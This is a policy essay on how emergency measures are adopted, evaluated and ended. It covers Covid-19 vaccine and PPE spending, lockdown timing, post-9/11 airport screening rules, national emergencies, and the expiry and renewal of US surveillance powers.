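Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020, also spent billions before anyone knew whether the spending would work. Companies normally finish testing a vaccine before mass-producing it, because most candidates fail. The government took on that risk by backing six candidates, two from each of three technologies, and paying for factories to start producing doses during the trials. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the cost of the doses, but nobody would receive them.

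The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The time saved came mainly from overlapping steps that companies usually do in sequence. The trials stayed large, with around 30,000 volunteers or more in each, and the FDA said it would expect a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective.

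The programme's budget grew from about $10 billion at its launch to about $18 billion by late 2020, and the government kept buying doses after that. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, put public spending on the two most successful vaccines, Pfizer's and Moderna's, at $31.9 billion by March 2022, of which $29.2 billion paid for doses. If a life is valued at $6.5 million, the usual American figure in 2010, the $31.9 billion in spending would have had to prevent about 4,900 deaths to break even.

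Fast vaccination almost certainly saved many lives. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Health Affairs*, compared US states that vaccinated quickly with slower ones and estimated that vaccination had prevented up to 140,000 American deaths by 9 May 2021. Estimates for longer periods vary widely. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated that vaccines had saved 3.2 million American lives by November 2022. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated about 2.5 million for the entire world up to 2024. These cannot both be right, because the estimate for the United States is higher than the one for the whole world. Either would make the vaccines one of the cheapest ways of saving lives that any government has paid for.

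Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for the vaccines' benefits. Pfizer took no government money for development, and the government's first order, $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, was payable only on delivery of a vaccine the FDA had cleared. Pfizer might have finished at about the same time without the programme. Moderna depended much more on public money for its trials and factories. Still, if the programme accounted for just 4 per cent of the deaths that Gupta and colleagues think vaccination prevented by May 2021, it repaid the whole $31.9 billion in five months.

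Several of the bets went badly. The FDA never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine in the United States, and Novavax's arrived in the summer of 2022, after most Americans who wanted a vaccine had received one. A Baltimore plant that made ingredients for two of the six vaccines contaminated a batch, and a congressional inquiry later found that nearly 400 million doses' worth of material had to be destroyed. Vaccine production also outpaced vaccination. Officials had promised 20 million vaccinations by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million people had received a first dose by then, and Congress had only just approved substantial funding for states to run clinics.

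These losses were in money and some time, but the trials separated good purchases from bad ones before the vaccines went into general use. The Paycheck Protection Program had no comparable check before the money went out. Loans were checked when firms asked for forgiveness, and the government forgave almost every one.

### Masks, gowns and Test and Trace

Britain has the fullest record of emergency buying, because the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry went through about 59,000 documents on the subject. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), by the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the British governments bought roughly £14.9 billion of personal protective equipment (PPE) and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Hallett credits officials with obtaining equipment at the scale the crisis demanded, in a market where prices rose by the day or even the hour, and does not conclude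 that they should have bought more slowly. The trouble began earlier, with a stockpile full of gaps and expired goods and no workable plan for buying more.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found in 2020 that the health department had spent £12.5 billion between February and July on 32 billion items that would have cost £2.5 billion a year earlier. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, reported in 2022 that the department had lost three quarters of the £12 billion it spent in the first year to inflated prices and unsuitable equipment. About £4 billion of the equipment was no use to the National Health Service (NHS), and the department planned to burn much of it to generate power.

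Officials also had to sort thousands of offers, and sorted them badly. They set up a High Priority Lane for suppliers recommended by ministers, MPs and senior officials, assuming that a recommendation made an offer more credible. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten suppliers in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds* quotes her as calling the system "inherently biased" towards people with connections to the government.

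One contract shows how this worked without anyone breaking a rule. In April 2020 the health department agreed to pay Ayanda Capital £252.5 million for 200 million masks. One of the company's advisers had served on the Board of Trade, a government advisory body, and an official in the trade department vouched for him. The conflict-of-interest form asked only about links to the health department, so the company truthfully declared none. The buyers received better guidance in spring 2021, about a year after the lane had closed.

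As in the United States, fraud was the smaller loss in the UK. McKeon (2026), in *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*, reports that the government estimated PPE fraud at £256 million, less than 3 per cent of what it wasted. Overpaying and buying too much cost far more.

NHS Test and Trace cost more than the equipment. It tested people for the virus and asked the contacts of those who tested positive to stay at home. Hallett puts the spending at a little over £25 billion, though critics often quote the £37 billion that Parliament budgeted over two years as if the service had spent it all. In March 2021 the Public Accounts Committee called the cost "unimaginable" and found no clear evidence that the service had reduced infections by enough to justify it. That October the committee concluded that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective of breaking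 chains of transmission. By late February 2021 its contact-tracing staff were busy for 11 per cent of their paid time, against a target of 50 per cent. People had registered the results of only 96 million of the 691 million rapid tests it had handed out.

An accident provides better evidence of what tracing did. In late September 2020 a spreadsheet ran out of room, and the service passed nearly 16,000 positive cases to its tracers days late. The error affected some areas much more than others for reasons unrelated to the virus, which made it a natural experiment. Fetzer and Graeber (2021, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*) found that infections then grew faster in the areas with more missing cases. They attributed more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 deaths to the delay, or about one death for every ten cases traced late.

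That ratio looks high, and the badly affected areas may have differed in ways the two economists could not see. But it would be hard to explain if the service had done nothing. The committee had asked whether anyone could show that the benefits justified the cost. The service could not, partly because it had been set up without a way to measure the benefits. The Inquiry's report on Test and Trace may help answer the question, but it had not been published as of July 2026.

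### The cost of a week

The loss from acting late is much easier to dispute than wasteful spending. Invoices document the waste, but evaluators have to estimate the loss from what would have happened if the government had acted sooner.

The British government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home a week later. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February "a lost month" and the whole response "too little, too late". It concludes that the stay-at-home order should have come a week earlier, and that if lighter measures had started sooner, a lockdown might have been shorter or perhaps unnecessary. A week's delay matters because, when infections double every few days, several times as many people are already infected by the time restrictions begin.

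Her report said that modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. A team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson produced the figure by fitting a model of the epidemic to the data and rerunning it with earlier restrictions. Newspapers gave the figure more attention than anything else in the report.

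Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed. In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its director general wrote that "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the result. He had also checked with Ferguson that the model moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so the 23,000 figure was not an estimate of the effect of moving the lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary replied, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" had been too definite. He stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one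 model.

The regulator's second point matters more than the dispute over wording. The statistician Simon Wood has argued, working backwards from the dates of deaths, that infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began on 23 March. If he is right, voluntary measures caused much of the fall, and the stay-at-home order added less than the Inquiry supposes. Starting the voluntary measures sooner would still have saved lives. The critics have a good case against the figure and against compulsion, but a weaker one against the claim that the government acted late. The figure also covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* makes clear that the Inquiry did not say the pandemic's total toll would have been lower.

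By autumn 2020, UK ministers had far better data than in March and ample warning of a second wave, so ignorance was no longer a reasonable defence for acting late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the one that England began on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Wales acted late and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. Four countries with different populations are a small sample, but this comparison is based on observed outcomes rather than an estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have done.

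Acting fast could also do harm, particularly when nobody had asked who would bear it. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) summarises the Inquiry's October 2026 report, which found that care had been an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic and that the restrictions on visiting care homes did "immense" harm. Hallett made a similar criticism of the lockdown in her earlier report, finding that none of the four governments had closely examined what closing schools would do to children or had a plan for lifting the restrictions.

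Australia closed its borders early, in March 2020, and fewer than 1,000 Australians died of the virus that year, but it was slow to vaccinate. It had relied mainly on two vaccines. Developers abandoned one, from the University of Queensland, in December 2020 because it caused false positive results in HIV tests, and the government restricted the other, AstraZeneca's, because it carried a rare risk of blood clots. Sydney and Melbourne spent months of 2021 in lockdown while the country waited for more Pfizer doses. The government's independent review, the *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Report* (Kruk, Bennett and Jackson, 2024), concluded that Australia had done well by international standards, but that the slow vaccination programme had cost the economy about A$31 billion. That sum would have bought many doses of other vaccines, even if some of those vaccines had failed.

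### Capacity built beforehand

Hallett thinks that better preparation would have saved money and also got equipment to hospitals sooner. Buyers normally have to choose between the two, but the price data allow a rough test of the claim. If Britain had kept all 32 billion items in store and thrown them away and replaced them every five years, it would have spent £500 million a year at 2019 prices, plus storage. The emergency purchases cost £12.5 billion, so before storage costs the stockpile would have broken even if a pandemic came once every 25 years, without counting any lives saved. Throwing everything away is also about the least efficient way to run a stockpile. Hospitals use gloves and aprons every day, so a government that supplied them from its stock before it expired would waste very little.

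Vaccines are the strongest case of earlier research making a fast response possible. Lalani and colleagues found that the American government put $337 million into research behind the mRNA vaccines between 1985 and 2019, about 1 per cent of what it eventually spent on them. Scientists working on a vaccine against MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. That head start, which Operation Warp Speed could hardly have bought at any price, let Moderna inject its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after the genome of the COVID-19 virus was published.

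South Korea had developed its testing capacity in response to an earlier failure. A MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. By early March 2020 the country was testing more than 10,000 people a day. On 12 March Britain stopped testing most people with mild symptoms because it did not have enough tests.

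Capacity that exists only on paper is worth much less. A 2019 index of health security ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness. Britain's plans for emergency buying had never been tested in a pandemic exercise, and the ministers who were reassured by them lost time as a result. The US government had been paying since 2012 to have a Baltimore plant ready for this kind of emergency, but the plant contaminated its vaccines.

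Hallett's recommendations include a standing pool of officials trained in emergency buying (Dunton, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*). Britain had no such pool in March 2020. A senior official who led much of the buying told the Inquiry that he had "no expertise in PPE", and the government had to call in an Army logistics brigade to organise deliveries. Training several hundred people would cost very little next to £10 billion. It is harder to keep them practising through quiet years, when ministers looking for savings will see a team with nothing to do.

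## Why do emergency measures outlast the emergency?

American airline passengers took off their shoes at checkpoints for 19 years because of one bomb that failed to explode. Over much the same period, Britain let its stock of protective equipment go out of date. A good account of what happens after a crisis has to explain why some measures last and others lapse.

### The ratchet and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government expands quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not all the way back to its old path, so after several crises it is much larger than it would otherwise have been. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, credit Higgs with combining ideology, crisis and the limits on government in one explanation.

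In Econlib's *Government Growth*, Higgs accepts that much of government's wartime expansion ended with the wars, but argues that new powers tended to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. In the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, he attributes this persistence to opportunists inside and outside government, who play a different part in each phase of a crisis.

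Spending figures only weakly support the theory that government stays larger after a crisis than it was before. American federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to about 43 per cent in 1944, but fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. Government had been growing for decades before the war, so the war may not have caused the extra percentage point. Laws fit the theory better. In 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do.

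*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) argues that the evidence for a ratchet, in which temporary powers become permanent, is weak. The paper responds to lawyers who wanted courts to enforce the constitution as strictly in an emergency as at any other time, partly because they feared a ratchet. Posner and Vermeule ask what mechanism would make a temporary power last, whether people come to prefer what they are used to, and why anyone should assume that a lasting increase in government power is bad. They also consider a ratchet towards more liberty.

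It is reasonable to doubt that emergency measures usually outlast the emergency, because it is easy to collect examples of measures that survived and forget the ones that lapsed. The Paycheck Protection Program, for example, stopped taking applications in May 2021. A measure may also survive because it is worth keeping, as hardened cockpit doors were. Vermeule (2008) uses as a benchmark a legislature that revises its estimate of a risk as evidence comes in and adjusts the government's powers to match. By that standard, a measure is locked in only if the reason for it has weakened and the legislature has not responded.

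Posner and Vermeule's request for a mechanism is the most useful part of their critique. Several measures adopted after 2001 suggest some answers.

### Blame

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with a bomb in his shoe. The TSA made shoe removal compulsory in 2006 and kept the rule until July 2025.

The shoe rule cost TSA very little because passengers bore nearly all of the cost. If it took 20 seconds for each of 700 million passengers a year, it used about 3.9 million hours of their time, worth $156 million at $40 an hour. If a destroyed airliner is a loss of $25 billion, the rule would break even by preventing one such loss every 160 years. Stewart and Mueller's 2018 figures imply that bombers would destroy an airliner only about once a century with all the existing security in place. For the shoe rule to be worth passengers' time, dropping it would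 have to raise that rate to about once every 60 years. Nobody measured the rule's effect, but that would be a large one for a check on a single hiding place.

Nobody would have blamed an official for keeping the shoe-removal rule. An official who dropped it would have received little credit for the 3.9 million hours saved, and would have been widely named in the press if a bomber had then used his shoes.

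In 2013 the head of the TSA, John Pistole, proposed lifting the post-9/11 ban on passengers carrying small pocket knives. He argued that a small knife could no longer bring down an airliner and that screeners should concentrate on bombs. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and he dropped the proposal within three months. The evidence about cockpit doors supported his argument, but flight attendants would still have faced the risk of knives in the cabin.

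TSA loosened the shoe rule gradually. It exempted young children in 2011 and people over 75 in 2012, and PreCheck members kept their shoes on from the start. Each exemption had its own justification, since a child or a vetted traveller is unlikely to be a bomber. Most European airports had never routinely asked passengers to take their shoes off. By 2015 TSA also had years of its own experience screening millions of passengers with their shoes on, but it did not act on that experience for another decade.

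### Quiet years

President Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, which widened his powers to call up reservists and the National Guard. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue (message published by The American Presidency Project, 2025). Every president since has given that notice. The 2025 notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (Federal Register), gave as its reason that "the terrorist threat continues". Zhang (2026) notes in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* that the 2026 notice came with little justification.

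It is hard to imagine a year that would lead a president to let emergency powers lapse. Supporters and critics of the powers both expect a year without an attack, so such a year changes nobody's mind. An attack would be a reason to keep the powers. Renewing them takes a signature, whereas letting them lapse amounts to announcing that the danger has passed.

Presidents have ended other emergencies. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, lists every emergency declared under the Act, including those over Panama (1988 to 1990), Libya (1986 to 2004), and Iraq (1990 to 2004). Each of these three concerned a particular government and ended after that government had fallen or changed course. The 2001 emergency concerns terrorism rather than a particular government, so there is no comparable moment at which a president could declare it over.

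Presidents renew the emergencies partly for practical reasons. Nine days later, Bush issued a companion order that lets the government freeze the assets of people and groups it designates as terrorists, and that order depends on a separate emergency. According to Zhang, experts consider the order a keystone of American foreign policy. If its emergency lapsed, the Treasury would lose the legal basis for many of its sanctions. Congress could have made the useful powers permanent and let the emergencies end, but that would require a vote, while the president can renew them each year by notice without one.

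### Money

The liquids rule dates from August 2006, when British police foiled a plot to carry liquid explosives onto airliners. TSA first banned almost all liquids from hand luggage, then about six weeks later allowed small amounts that fit in a quart-sized bag. Santana and Grantham-Philips (2025), in *Airport security is poised to finally move on from post-9/11 era*, give two reasons for the change. The FBI and other laboratories had found that such small amounts could not blow up an airliner, and so many passengers were checking their toiletries that the ban was straining airlines' baggage systems.

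TSA then limited containers to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), and that limit has lasted twenty years. The total ban may have ended sooner partly because it imposed a large cost on a few airlines, which could complain to TSA directly. The limit slightly inconveniences hundreds of millions of people, few of whom will ever write to their member of Congress about it.

The limit also lasted for a good reason. Older X-ray machines have trouble telling one liquid from another, and newer computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images, do it much better. London's Heathrow lifted its limit after spending £1 billion on new equipment, according to *Liquids Rules Are Finally Changing At Some Airports* (2026). Ireland's Shannon airport dropped its limit on 7 September 2026, five years after installing the scanners (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*).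 Part of that delay came from doubts about how well the scanners performed, which led the European Commission to reimpose the limit in September 2024 at airports that had relaxed it.

The United States still enforced its limit on liquids in September 2026. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) describes a plan to let only PreCheck members carry full bottles of water, and only at selected airports. TSA lacks the money to install the technology nationwide, even in PreCheck lanes alone, according to FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026). Outlook Traveller's *TSA Relaxes US Airport Security* reports that 285 airports have scanners so far and that the rollout is expected to end in 2043. At most American checkpoints, then, the original reason for the rule still holds, and the rule persists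 because the machines are being replaced slowly.

TSA still lacks funding for the scanners that would let it retire the liquids rule, even though passengers have paid a September 11 Security Fee since 2002. The fee is now $5.60 for a one-way trip. A dedicated fee protects an agency's budget in quiet years, when other programmes have to compete for money. But in 2013 Congress raised the fee and set aside more than $1 billion a year of the proceeds to reduce the deficit. Lowering the fee would now increase the deficit, so it has supporters with no interest in airports.

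PreCheck gives TSA a financial interest in keeping its screening rules, because members pay about $80 for five years largely to avoid standard screening. Keith Jeffries, a former TSA director at Los Angeles airport, told Santana and Grantham-Philips that the effect of looser rules on enrolment was "the million-dollar question". TSA now offers some relaxations to members first. Associated Press' *TSA brings back gate access for some people without plane tickets* (2026) reports that eligible members can once again see friends off at the gate at some airports, which almost nobody without a ticket had been able to do since soon after the 2001 attacks. This doesn't prove that TSA is protecting its revenue, since vetted people are a sensible group to start with and TSA also ended the shoe rule despite the risk to enrolment.

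Organised support explains why the grants lasted better than it explains why the screening rules did. Members of the House formed a caucus for the urban security grants, but there was no caucus for the rule that passengers take off their shoes. Scanner makers stand to gain from replacing the liquids rule. The screening rules lasted mostly without a lobby, which suggests that fear of blame was enough to keep them in place.

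### Nobody kept score

Quiet Skies was a TSA programme that flagged passengers for extra attention because of their travel patterns and other signs, even if they weren't on a watchlist. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program* traces it to 2012. In 2018 TSA extended it, and air marshals began watching flagged passengers in airports and on flights.

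In November 2020 the DHS inspector general reported that TSA had never developed goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked. TSA also had no central office to make sure that staff handled passengers' data properly, and it did not always follow its own guidance. It accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations and kept the programme running for another four and a half years.

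Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, ended TSA's Quiet Skies programme in June 2025. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* quotes her department's claim that the programme had cost $200 million a year without stopping a single attack. Ending it was a good decision, but this was a poor argument for it, because a programme that deterred attackers could have the same record. TSA needed some other measure, such as whether air marshals ever learned anything useful about the people they followed.

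The cost is uncertain. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, put it at about $1.2 million for the first six years. The group may have meant $1.2 billion, which is six years at $200 million a year. But even that looks too high, because the marshals did not start following people until 2018 and the earlier years should have cost much less. It is also unclear how much the government saved by ending the assignment, because the marshals stayed on the payroll.

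The dispute over ending the programme was almost entirely about politics. Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had joined the Republicans, had been on the programme's list in 2024 and was director of national intelligence by the time of the dispute. The Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2025) accused the Biden administration of sparing its friends, including a Democratic senator's husband, and of targeting its opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, denied this in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025). He said the system had selected Gabbard automatically, as it would have under either party, and that closing the programme would make the country less safe. He had no evidence for the safety claim, and Noem had none for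 hers, because TSA had never collected any.

Not all staff defended the programme. Empower Oversight (2025), a group that represents whistleblowers, credits air marshals with exposing it and says they faced leak investigations as a result.

### What finally ended them

When Noem dropped the shoe rule in July 2025, she said that security technology had "changed dramatically" (Axios) and cited a pilot programme showing that TSA had the equipment it needed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The United States also wanted faster queues in time for the World Cup and the Olympics, which it was about to host, according to Due (2025), a reporter on Long Island. Officers could still ask some passengers to remove their shoes.

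New equipment cannot be the only reason the shoe rule ended, because PreCheck members had been keeping their shoes on for more than a decade. But officials who cite a better machine are less likely to be blamed than those who cite a cost-benefit study, because they have replaced a safeguard rather than just removed it. The same reasoning probably helped Heathrow and Shannon drop their old rule, although their new scanners did the same job.

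New leadership helped end both of the American measures that were dropped in 2025. Noem had not introduced either, so she could drop them without admitting a mistake. Ending Quiet Skies also let her criticize the previous administration, which gave her a stronger incentive to act than the inspector general's audit had given anyone at TSA.

Evidence worked fastest against the total ban on liquids, because laboratories could test the danger directly and had results within weeks, and airlines wanted the ban lifted. GAO's criticism of the behaviour detection programme took seven years to have the same effect, even with help from Congress. Audits seem to help mainly when someone with power already favours their conclusions.

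### Panic and neglect

Governments often let stockpiles and laboratories decay, even though fear of blame should make them keep these too. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, called this pattern in global health a cycle of panic and neglect. Governments spend heavily during an outbreak, lose interest when it ends, and are unprepared for the next one. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a 2017 report by a working group the Bank convened, estimated that better preparedness in poorer countries would cost roughly 50 cents to $1.50 per person a year.

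Under Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirator masks after the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s. In 2011, facing a large deficit, the state stopped paying to store and maintain them. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, reporters for Reveal and the *Los Angeles Times* found in March 2020, when the state was searching for ventilators and masks. The masks would have expired by then unless the state had kept replacing them, but the ventilators and hospitals might still have been usable.

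Rules like the shoe rule stay in force until someone repeals them, while stockpiles like the masks expire unless someone pays to renew them. The shoe rule took up passengers' time, which never appeared in a budget, but the ventilators were a budget line that a governor could cut. Blame for a bad cut also comes late. Jerry Brown, the governor who cut the ventilators, had left office more than a year before the pandemic reached California.

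The cancellation of American mRNA vaccine projects in 2025 is a less typical case. In May the Department of Health and Human Services ended a Moderna contract worth about $590 million for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. In August it announced it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine.

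He is partly right about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months and new variants weakened it. But he ignores severe illness and death, which the vaccines did much more to prevent, and speed, the main reason to pay for this technology before a pandemic.

The 22 projects would not have needed to achieve much to justify their cost. If a life is valued at $6.5 million, $500 million is equivalent to 77 lives. By Gupta and colleagues' upper estimate, vaccination prevented an average of about 900 American deaths a day in its first five months, so having the vaccine a week earlier might have saved some 6,000 people. Assuming a one in ten chance of a similar pandemic while the research was still useful, the projects would break even if they had a one in eight chance of bringing a vaccine forward by a week. Some of the 22 were probably weak, and a careful review might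 have cut them.

Kennedy was paying close attention when he made this decision, so it was not neglect. Like Noem, who had ended Quiet Skies two months before, he was a new secretary ending something he had not started. But the evidence for mRNA vaccines was among the strongest for any measure that governments adopted in the pandemic.

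## Do expiry dates and compulsory reviews work?

The usual remedy for a measure that outlasts its purpose is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The reasoning is that if officials won't repeal measures for fear of blame, the measures should expire by default and their supporters should have to justify keeping them.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A permanent law takes a large effort to pass but then stays in force without further votes. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, because doubters will accept it for a few years, but its supporters have to win again at each renewal. Gersen thinks this suits newly recognised risks. Legislators who act soon after a shock know little, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned since.

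All this depends on legislators reconsidering the measure at the second vote. If doubters accept a harsh measure because it is temporary, and the legislature then renews it out of habit, the expiry clause has only made a permanent measure easier to pass.

### From sixteen expiring sections to three

The Patriot Act's expiry date was a concession to doubters, including Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader. Doyle (2005) explained in *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* that several of the new surveillance powers would lapse on 31 December 2005, except for investigations begun or offences committed before then.

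Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire, and Congress kept them all. In March 2006 it made 14 permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2006). It set a new expiry date for the other two and for a related power from 2004. One of the three allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Another, section 215, let the FBI obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The 2004 power, the "lone wolf" provision, let the government watch a foreigner suspected of terrorism without showing a link to any group.

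The renewal did require the FBI to get a senior official's approval before seeking library, medical or tax records under section 215. Congress also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. He reported in 2007 that the FBI had misused the letters and undercounted them in its reports to Congress. The audit was the most useful result of the 2006 deadline, even though the power to issue the letters had no expiry date.

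After that, renewal became routine. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions between 2005 and 2019. Five lasted a year or less, and Congress put at least two into must-pass spending laws.

### The telephone records

From May 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used section 215 to collect records of nearly every call that certain American telephone companies carried. The records showed the numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not the conversation. The NSA had been doing this since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. When it had grounds to link a number to terrorism, it could look up every number in contact with that one, then every number in contact with those, and then repeat the step. If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others, the three steps would take in up to a million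 numbers.

Congress twice extended section 215 without amending it while the NSA did this in secret. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that the 9/11 Commission proposed in 2004. Its first full-time chairman was sworn in five days before the first article appeared. The board's members took classified briefings, read secret court opinions and watched the NSA demonstrate the system.

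The board's chairman told Congress that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly it duplicated the FBI's own work. A separate group appointed by President Obama had already concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to Cato Institute testimony to Congress.

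Two of the board's five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that its value could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an unknown plot. She is right in principle, since a safeguard can be worth having before anyone needs it. But the board had seven years of investigations to examine, and a tool that added almost nothing to any of them is unlikely to be decisive in the next. The board also adopted the 9/11 Commission's rule that the executive should have to show that a power "actually materially enhances security".

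Evidence alone did not end the programme. In November 2014 a bill to stop the bulk collection fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate. A similar bill also fell short on 23 May 2015, by 57 votes to 42. The three provisions expired on 1 June, and the next day the Senate passed that bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 67 votes to 32. The deadline was not the only reason the bill passed, because an appeals court had ruled in early May that section 215 did not authorise the programme. But the bill gained ten votes in the ten days after 23 May, and the main change in that time was the expiry of the powers.

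Under the new law the companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a number that a judge had approved. The new programme was better targeted but not much more useful. In 2018 the NSA began deleting three years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to hold, and it soon shut the programme down. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the cost at over $100 million in three years. In that time the programme produced 15 intelligence reports and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. Two board members concluded that "the game is not worth the candle", although they thought a better-designed programme might succeed.

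By then the administration had asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent, even though the NSA no longer used it. The board published its findings less than three weeks before the next deadline, 15 March 2020. The powers lapsed, though probably not because of the findings. According to the digital rights group EFF (2020), the Senate passed a 77-day extension, but the House left Washington without voting on it. That May, House leaders withdrew a longer renewal after President Trump, angry about surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened to veto it. The three provisions still applied to investigations begun before the deadline.

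### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect the messages Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search for those without a warrant.

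The oversight board that condemned the telephone programme reported in 2014 that Section 702 was valuable and that more than a quarter of the NSA's terrorism reports drew on it. The same members, with the same access, came to opposite conclusions about the two programmes, which is a good reason to trust both findings.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 law made 56 changes. The FBI's searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). The fall began before the law passed, when the FBI was tightening its own rules as a deadline approached, and Congress then put many of those rules into the law. The counts also leave out untracked searches that the Justice Department's inspector general found an FBI filtering tool had run.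 Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, thinks most of those searches would have complied with the rules, but he concedes that there is no data to check this.

The 2024 renewal also shortened the interval to two years, ending on 20 April 2026. Earlier renewals had lasted more than five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*). Before that date, House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one. Congress then extended the law by ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*) and later by another 45. In June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a longer extension, the House failed to pass a short one, and the law expired on 12 June.

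The evidence about the programme had barely changed during those weeks. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of a loyalist mortgage official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Distrust of the people who will use a power is a legitimate reason to withhold it, but Democrats did not need a review to reach that judgement. The oversight board could not have provided one, because Trump had removed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum, and only its staff could report.

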